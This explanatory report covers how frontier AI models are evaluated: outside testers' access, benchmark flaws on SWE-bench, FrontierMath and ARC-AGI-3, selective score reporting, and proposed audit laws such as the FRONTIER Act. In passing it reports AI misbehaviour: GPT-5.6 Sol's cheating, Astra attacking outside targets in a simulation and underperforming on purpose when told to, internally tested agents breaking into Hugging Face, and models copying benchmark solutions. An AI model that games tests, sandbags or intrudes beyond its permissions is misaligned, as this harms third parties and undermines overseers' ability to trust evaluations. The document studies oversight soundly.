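| Test | Access | Time | Safeguards | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Final model, a version with fewer restrictions, and full written reasoning | Not stated | Reduced in one version | METR, with OpenAI's approval |
| UK AISI on Astra | Pre-release model and full written reasoning | Limited, length not stated | Cyber filters off | OpenAI in its system card, then UK AISI |
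| Apollo on Astra | Near-final model, with written reasoning for two days | Three days | Not stated | OpenAI in its system card |
| SecureBio on Astra | Pre-release model, a version that rarely refuses, and two versions with safeguards | Not stated | Off for tests of ability, on for tests of refusals | OpenAI in its system card |

Limited time affected the results. UK AISI could not finish testing how well people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent. Apollo had never seen Sol's written reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with an older model to judge whether Astra recognised tests more often. UK AISI also found that long cyber tasks were missing up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that ordinary users would see, which could make it harder for anyone outside OpenAI to monitor the model.

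METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential information, and it says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on information it had not made public. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

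METR's openness about these terms makes its report more credible, but if a developer did block a report, the public might never know it existed. Evaluators also depend on developers for early access to the next model, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on factories for their next job. There is no evidence that this dependence influenced METR, whose report describes Sol's cheating in detail. Models with public weights are an exception, since anyone with enough computing power can test them. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested one such model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

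### Whether outside results changed a release

Neither METR's account of Sol nor OpenAI's account of Astra describes an outside result changing a release decision. The system card OpenAI published on the day of Astra's release includes the finding that the model had attacked outside targets in UK AISI's simulation, so OpenAI knew this before the release. It still released Astra, with a monitoring system that can pause the model's work when it detects serious misbehaviour.

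Outside testers may have influenced developers in ways the public can't see. OpenAI asks testers who get round its safeguards to send in their methods so it can fix the weaknesses. A developer might also delay a release after a bad result without explaining why.

The July incidents had a more visible effect. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. But by then another company had already been harmed, and testing before release should prevent such harm.

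Short tests just before a release are also poorly suited to answering some of the most important questions. METR points out that they can't show whether training is teaching models to evade a developer's monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that assessors study a developer's internal incidents and whether its AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

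## Public benchmarks as a common measure of AI models

Public benchmarks let anyone compare rival models on the same tasks. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and independent groups run many of the same benchmarks. UK AISI also compares models on the same tasks, using its own tests.

Comparing AI models by their scores on a public benchmark is fair only if the models have not seen the questions before, the marking is correct, and everyone runs the test under the same conditions. If the score is also used to decide whether a model is fit for release, people must agree on a pass mark.

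### SWE-bench Verified: leaked questions and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a public Python project. The model gets a description of the bug and the code as it stood before programmers fixed it, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 from an older benchmark, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems for faults.

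The review missed many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to write.

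The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models often failed. That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, from a research group that runs benchmarks independently, gives an earlier estimate of only 5–10%. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

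Models had also seen some of the questions in training, a problem called contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for leaks. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't report how often this happened, so readers can't work out how much of any model's score came from memory.

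Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out, because a model that has memorised the original fix can also supply the function name that a faulty test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, and a model that solved everything except the 82 faulty problems would score about 84%. Near that level, further gains may reflect memorisation more than skill.

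OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited SWE-bench Pro as well, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its advice. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which may explain the passes, but the model may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

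### FrontierMath: wrong answers in a secret test

Keeping questions secret is the obvious defence against contamination. FrontierMath consists of original problems by expert mathematicians, and Epoch has published only twelve of them. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short program that produces its answer, and a computer checks that answer against the stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong.

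In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Of the 50 hardest problems, known as Tier 4, it corrected or removed 19.

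Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The rankings were therefore more reliable than the scores, as with teachers' grades in England. People who had used FrontierMath to find the best model at maths had not been badly misled. But if a developer had promised extra safeguards above a certain score, an unchanged model could have crossed that threshold in June.

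The secrecy is also incomplete. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see them and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch held back. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) criticises the two organisations for not disclosing the arrangement until OpenAI announced o3, and for relying on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement. The 50 withheld questions offer a check on this, because a model trained on the others should do noticeably worse on them.

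### ARC-AGI-3: two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports Astra's results on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long.

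| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more than it did with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

In July, OpenAI complained about the benchmark's official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its products do.

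To compare Astra with a rival, a tester should run both models under the same conditions, which the Standard harness provides. To find out what customers can get from Astra, it makes more sense to test it with the features OpenAI built for it. An assessor worried about misuse needs the best harness available, because an attacker would choose that one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when run with a harness built by Nvidia, so the lower score was a poor measure of the most the model could do.

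Scores from different harnesses are not comparable. TNW admits that it was among the outlets that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Harness effects are usually smaller than this. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Differences of that size can still reorder closely matched models.

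### Developers' scores and independent runs

If a developer exaggerates a model's benchmark score, someone else who runs the same benchmark on that model should get a lower one. Epoch AI checked this for one model from each of eight developers, using GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
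| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Six of the eight reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average gap is 0.7 points. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Without that score, the average gap is 1.1 points. None of the individual gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare.

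The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations on this test. It can't rule out routine exaggerations of a point or two, because a single model's gap would have to be at least about 4 points to stand out from the noise. All eight models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the harness can affect scores less on a multiple-choice test than on a coding task or a game.

Larger gaps occur even on GPQA Diamond. In October 2024, Anthropic claimed 65% for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in test settings but could not identify them, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt they used.

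Developers often compare their models with rivals less carefully than they test their own. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with public weights. In 22 of them, the developer copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, which may have used different test conditions. Only eight developers reran the rival models in a single set-up, and only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party.

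A developer also chooses which benchmarks to report. According to the blog Live in the Future, the Chinese company DeepSeek put its V4 model two months behind the leading American models on tests it had selected itself. The American government's testers at CAISI put the lag at eight months on tests they had fixed in advance. A model can be two months behind at one task and eight months behind at another, so the blog goes too far when it concludes that developers' own benchmarks exaggerate China's progress fourfold. But tests fixed in advance are better evidence, because nobody can leave out the ones on which a model does badly.

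### Choosing which result to publish

Honestly reported scores can still mislead if a developer runs many tests and publishes only the best. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, all equally good, and each test result typically misses the true level by 2.5 points. On average, the best of the ten results will be nearly 4 points too high.

The scores Meta published for its Llama 4 models in 2025 led to accusations of this kind of selection. BusinessGhana reported at the time that Meta had admitted promoting scores for a version that differed from the one it gave developers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its results. But *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, later said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used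 different models for different benchmarks.

Developers can select favourable scores without intending to deceive. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that computers can search it. The researchers ran the models with many differently worded instructions and found that most developers had reported scores above the middle of the resulting range. These developers may have kept the wording that worked best while they were building the model.

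Some testers have since tightened their practice. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses and labels them, and TNW reports that Artificial Analysis has added more private test sets to its index to prevent gaming. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting scheme that would mark any score that only the developer has reported.

Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of Astra and found that several published scores had changed within hours. Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Tier 4 has 41 unpublished problems, and these percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, so four problems accounted for the initial drop of about ten points. The reported rate at which Astra made up facts fell from 4.2% to 2% and then rose again. Some changes helped Anthropic, whose models'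 scores rose on a healthcare test.

OpenAI said that most tests have a few points of noise and that it had corrected the scores to reflect the models available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, head of benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common but that companies should say what they changed. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected that OpenAI had rerun tests to get better numbers. Several figures soon returned to their original values, which confusion at OpenAI would explain at least as well as a deliberate strategy. OpenAI also states that its scores are the highest achieved at any level of effort, so readers should not take them as typical results.

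### What public benchmarks do well

Outsiders exposed many of these faults because they could inspect the tests. The public SWE-bench problems let OpenAI show contamination in its rivals' models as well as its own, and ARC Prize's public games let it test the harness. Outsiders could not inspect OpenAI's private protein test, so they had no chance to spot its telltale label. FrontierMath's secrecy also meant that few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could look for wrong answers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that private tests stay useful only as long as their owners choose to maintain them.

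*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from different benchmarks to put models on a common scale, even if they have not all taken the same tests. Suppose models A and B both took an easy coding test, while B and C took a hard maths test. B's two results show how much harder the maths test is, so a researcher can estimate how A compares with C. Real data include many such overlaps, and a statistical model uses them to estimate each test's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. Examiners use the same principle to link exam papers that share some questions.

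The links are weaker than in an examination, because much of the data from outside Epoch comes from tests that used different harnesses for different models. Models also reach the top of most benchmarks within months, according to Epoch AI's staff in their podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* Once every good model scores close to 100%, the test can barely separate them, and researchers need a harder one. The common scale makes it easier to switch, because a new test needs only some models in common with the old ones.

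### No agreed pass mark for safety

A common scale can show that one model is more capable than another, but it doesn't set a passing score or show that either model is safe to release. Epoch AI uses such a scale for its Capabilities Index and warns that the index's absolute values are "meaningless by themselves".

SWE-bench, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 all measure ability, and more ability can make a model both more useful and more dangerous. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model's perfect ExploitBench score as an achievement, although the same skill led OpenAI to classify the model as Critical. A safety limit on such a test would therefore be a maximum score, and the usual errors would have the opposite effect to the one they have with a minimum. Memorised answers could put a harmless model over the limit (a false fail), while faulty tests or a poor harness could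 keep a dangerous model under it (a false pass). If a rule had required stronger safeguards at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have triggered it on one harness but not the other.

More direct tests of safety sometimes come with a limit, but in the clearest cases a single developer chose it. xAI set a limit on the MASK honesty benchmark, and OpenAI set an indicative threshold for SecureBio's virology questions. Neither limit binds other companies, and a good honesty score doesn't show how much biological risk a model poses.

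Developers also vary considerably in how they report tests of chemical and biological risk, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The paper recommends that they announce in advance which results would indicate a substantially higher risk than expected. A company that did so could not easily change its threshold after seeing the score. Other companies could still set different thresholds, so a shared pass mark would need developers or a regulator to specify the test version, the harness, the treatment of refusals and the passing score.

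Even then, a maximum score is easier to game than a pass mark, because a model can stay under a danger limit by doing badly on purpose, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to.

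## Laws and proposals for outside checks on AI releases

A regulator could set the shared pass mark that AI benchmarks lack. Most laws and bills instead require developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, and some also require an outside auditor. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

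The table compares the main schemes. The FRONTIER Act is a bill that Congress has not passed, and the White House accord is voluntary.

| Scheme | Sets the standard | Tests or audits | Chooses and pays the outsider | Sees the results | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | EU law in outline, developer in detail | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Developer, or the European Commission for its own tests | The Commission's AI Office | Developer or the Commission |
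| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer, with outsiders if it wants them | Developer | The public, in summary | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer, within federal minimum rules | Outside auditor | Developer | Officials and, with redactions, the public | Developer, or the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Federal law in outline, verifier's approved plan in detail | Licensed verifier | Developer | Commerce Department in full, the public with redactions | Developer, or the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |
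| White House accord | Developers | Internal team and outside auditor | Developer | A committee of the developer's board | Developer |

### Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act does not require an outside tester, but the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show they comply, generally does. A signatory may skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as an earlier model that went through the Code's process, or if the company searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

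The European Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the developer does not choose the assessor. The law does not require the Commission to do this before each release. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

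California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also report how far third parties took part in assessing it, but they can comply by reporting that none did. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

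Illinois goes further with SB 315, a frontier safety bill that requires annual independent audits from 2028. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state passed the bill shortly before members of Congress published their own draft.

Other states have considered private verifiers, which a government licenses and developers hire. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a law that Connecticut enacted in 2026, which lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot. A developer certified by one of them would have an advantage in court but could still lose. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

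California's SB 813 proposed protecting AI developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private body that the state attorney general had accredited. The Institute for Law & AI says the bill failed in this session, but Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that it had been signed. Another California measure, AB 1405, provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

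### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed American plan for outside checks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the US House on 23 July 2026. It covers any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires more of larger developers.

A large developer is one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether it had followed that framework. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The auditor could see unredacted records and question staff, but the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive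 papers on site and could limit note-taking.

The developer would choose its own risk thresholds, within minimum rules set by a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. Such an audit could have settled whether xAI broke its rule on lying or whether OpenAI followed its framework. It would be less useful if a framework's requirements were too weak.

Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies meet these thresholds. The verifier would judge whether a company's framework and safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the company followed them. It would also cover models that the company only uses internally, which matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face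 were being tested internally.

The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. METR had no such protection when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had to approve its report. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it was responding to the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy.

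The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This is close to the surprise repeat tests in Gujarat, but the bill lets officials decide whether to order any. If they never do, the power would give verifiers little reason to be careful.

### A standard without a number

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier must decide whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

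Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of that disaster at 1% expects $10 billion in harm and approves the safeguards. Another puts the chance at 10%, expects $100 billion in harm and rejects them. Both have followed the law, and nobody has the data to show which estimate is better. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

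Verifiers could use different tests too. To get a licence, each would submit a plan listing its proposed benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary would have to find every part adequate. Supporters of private verifiers see this as an advantage because competing organisations can update their methods faster than a government can rewrite a rule. But if one adequate plan is easier to satisfy than the others, a developer has a reason to hire the verifier that wrote it. Two developers could then hold approvals that mean different things, as degrees from two medical schools could before the national test.

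The under secretary could reduce this problem by making every verifier run some of the same tests under the same conditions. The bill allows minimum requirements for assessments, so this would probably not require a new law.

### Who could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could not block a release, and a developer would not need its approval before launching a model. If the verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

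The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, in which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later challenge it in court. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day, and a person who broke one deliberately could go to prison for up to 10 years.

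These strong powers apply only when the danger is present or impending. If a verifier concluded that a company's safeguards were poor but could not say that disaster was close, the developer would have to explain its plans, and the under secretary would see the verifier's opinion of them. The bill itself does not require the developer to carry out the recommendations. It leaves officials to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory, and much of the scheme's force would depend on those rules.

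The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, confirms this reading. This would give developers some protection from arbitrary orders, but the public would depend heavily on one cabinet member's willingness to act.

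### The bill's effect on state audits

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers over catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reports. That limit has no delayed start date, but the federal checks would take time to begin. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If officials took the full 180 days and licensed someone on the last day, the first verifier might start about 18 months after the law passed.

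The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads, calls the bill the strongest federal proposal to date. But in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, it asks Congress to keep state laws until their federal replacements are ready, and to clarify some of the auditing provisions. One of these is unclear because it lets officials ask for a redacted copy of the yearly audit, while another clause requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

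Trahan has since changed her position on state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she published an outline under which stricter state laws would remain in force. She had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

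LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the original bill waiting in the House energy and commerce committee in September. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. If it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but a Republican president could still veto the bill.

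The dispute over state laws is partly about cost. Keith quotes Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, as wanting one national standard because differing state rules burden smaller businesses most. This objection is weaker against this bill's audits, which apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

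Under the accord, an outsider is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could therefore find that a filter worked as intended even if it was far too weak. The accord also does not promise that the public or the government will see the report.

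Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One might hire a firm that helped to design the controls it was checking, or leave the main risks out of the contract. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so stricter rules could bring it business, but the accord does have the gaps she describes.

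The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single way of testing. An industry standards body, now under discussion, could supply a common method, much as UK medical schools now set one pass mark together. But its members would still be setting the standard for their own products, and there is no counterpart to the General Medical Council to approve that standard.

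The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The same article says that in June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

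### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but belong to an outside organisation. ANI reported the same month that Sam Altman of OpenAI had pledged to match the commitment.

Evaluators embedded at a company for months could learn things that a short test before release, such as Apollo's three days with Astra, can't reveal. They could follow a model through training, read about incidents as they happen and see whether managers overrule safety staff.

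Boeing's experience shows that people inside a company may not pass on what they learn. An evaluator employed by another organisation has less to fear from the company's managers, but would still need a right to report bad news outside the company. A promise the company can later withdraw is a poor guarantee of that right.

### Four levels of assurance

People who rely on an audit need to know how deep it went, and Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to show this. Auditors get more access at higher levels. This access may include the model's inner workings, the training process, records of decisions and of how the company used its computers, and interviews with staff.

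**Level 1** is an audit of a particular system, with limited access to confidential information. Brundage and colleagues want all frontier developers to reach this level.

**Level 2** covers the company as well as the model, and gives auditors greater access. For Astra, an auditor might read the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and interview its members, instead of relying on the published conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this level soon.

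**Level 3** relies on fewer assumptions and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. To check that a company had disclosed all its training runs, for example, an auditor would have to compare the company's account with independent evidence of what its computers had done.

**Level 4** is meant to rule out significant deception by the company. The auditor would need continuous checks that work even if staff hide a model or supply false records. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues ask companies to help test methods for reaching them.

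The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access that looks closest to Level 2. A verifier could ask for any information reasonably necessary for its work, and would have to report any serious limit on what it saw. It could still miss a record it did not know existed.

Deep access also exposes trade secrets and dangerous information. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site, or having an AI system summarise material that outsiders may not see. The second method requires the auditor to trust the summary. They also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true. For example, OpenAI's changes to a model after release could make an earlier audit's result misleading.

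### Developers that hire their own referees

The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers that certify them. A verifier with high standards might then lose work to a more lenient one. Gujarat's factory auditors had the same incentive to be lenient.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. It would also have to disclose its funding. But the bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. The threat to the licence also works only if somebody discovers the mistake, so it is a slower and less certain punishment than losing a client.

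The small number of clients makes this worse. With about five companies in the top group, a verifier might have two clients and lose half its income if one left. The bill requires verifiers to show their independence from the AI industry but provides no funding for them from outside it. Its ban on pay that depends on results covers only the yearly audit, and it leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations.

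Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also propose a non-profit body that would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. These measures would limit the damage from the client's power over the auditor, but the client would still pay for the audit.

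### Other ways to appoint and pay assessors

A regulator could assign the verifier, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so that a developer could no longer reward a lenient one with more work. If only two or three verifiers were qualified, the regulator could rotate them instead of choosing at random.

Under **pooled funding**, every large developer would pay into a fund that pays assessors at a fixed rate, which separates paying an assessor from choosing one. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay fees to cover the cost of their registration, and Congress could use a similar charge for the fund. This would work even if each company had only one qualified assessor, but an assessor could still be lenient with a company it hoped to work for later.

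The Institute for Law & AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for damage has a reason to examine the developer properly and charge more for poor safeguards. An insurer that is too lenient loses its own money, whereas a verifier mainly risks its reputation and licence.

Insurance works best for losses that are common enough to price and small enough to pay. An insurer that covers only the first $1 billion of damage would lose as much in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to work hardest on preventing the larger one. Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless insurer could collect premiums for years before its mistake became visible. Brundage and colleagues mention that some insurers have asked to exclude AI from their policies, and call on governments to settle the question quickly.

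**Government testing** doesn't depend on a developer hiring the tester. UK AISI and its American counterpart already test models from several companies, and Crowell & Moring describe a proposal by Senator Mark Warner for a testing and verification process led by the American standards agency NIST. A government laboratory can give every developer the same test, which competing verifiers may not. It still needs the developer's cooperation to see a model before release, unless a law gives it a right of access. Political leaders may also pressure its staff, especially if they want a national company to beat its competitors.

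These methods can be combined. A government could run a common set of dangerous-capability tests while verifiers, paid from a central fund, examined each company's decisions and records. Insurance could cover smaller, more frequent losses.

### Too few assessors and no settled standard

Defenders of the developers' role can reply that few outsiders are able to do this work. Both the EU's code and the proposed FRONTIER Act allow for a shortage. The code excuses companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, and the Act would require companies to hire a verifier only after the government has licensed one that can take them on. The bill would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand.

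Desai adds that the necessary skills are split between two professions. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while auditors know how to examine evidence and internal controls. Neither group is automatically qualified to judge everything. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialist work, and Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia, but both would rely on the same few experts.

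The shortage of expert evaluators is a good reason to introduce the hardest checks gradually, but not to let developers choose and pay their assessors, because the same experts can be paid from a central fund. Companies also make the shortage worse when they hire away the best evaluators.

The lack of a settled standard is harder to deal with. A law that set a passing score now might choose the wrong one, and developers would start training their models to reach it. But an auditor's approval might mean very little if the law set no standard at all.

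Without waiting for the science to advance, an auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, used the version of the model it described, told its board about bad results and followed its own release rules. Existing audit methods suit these questions fairly well. Desai describes a new American service that combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with certification of its AI agents, and repeats the technical tests every three months. The service does not determine how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, a question that verifiers would face under the FRONTIER Act.
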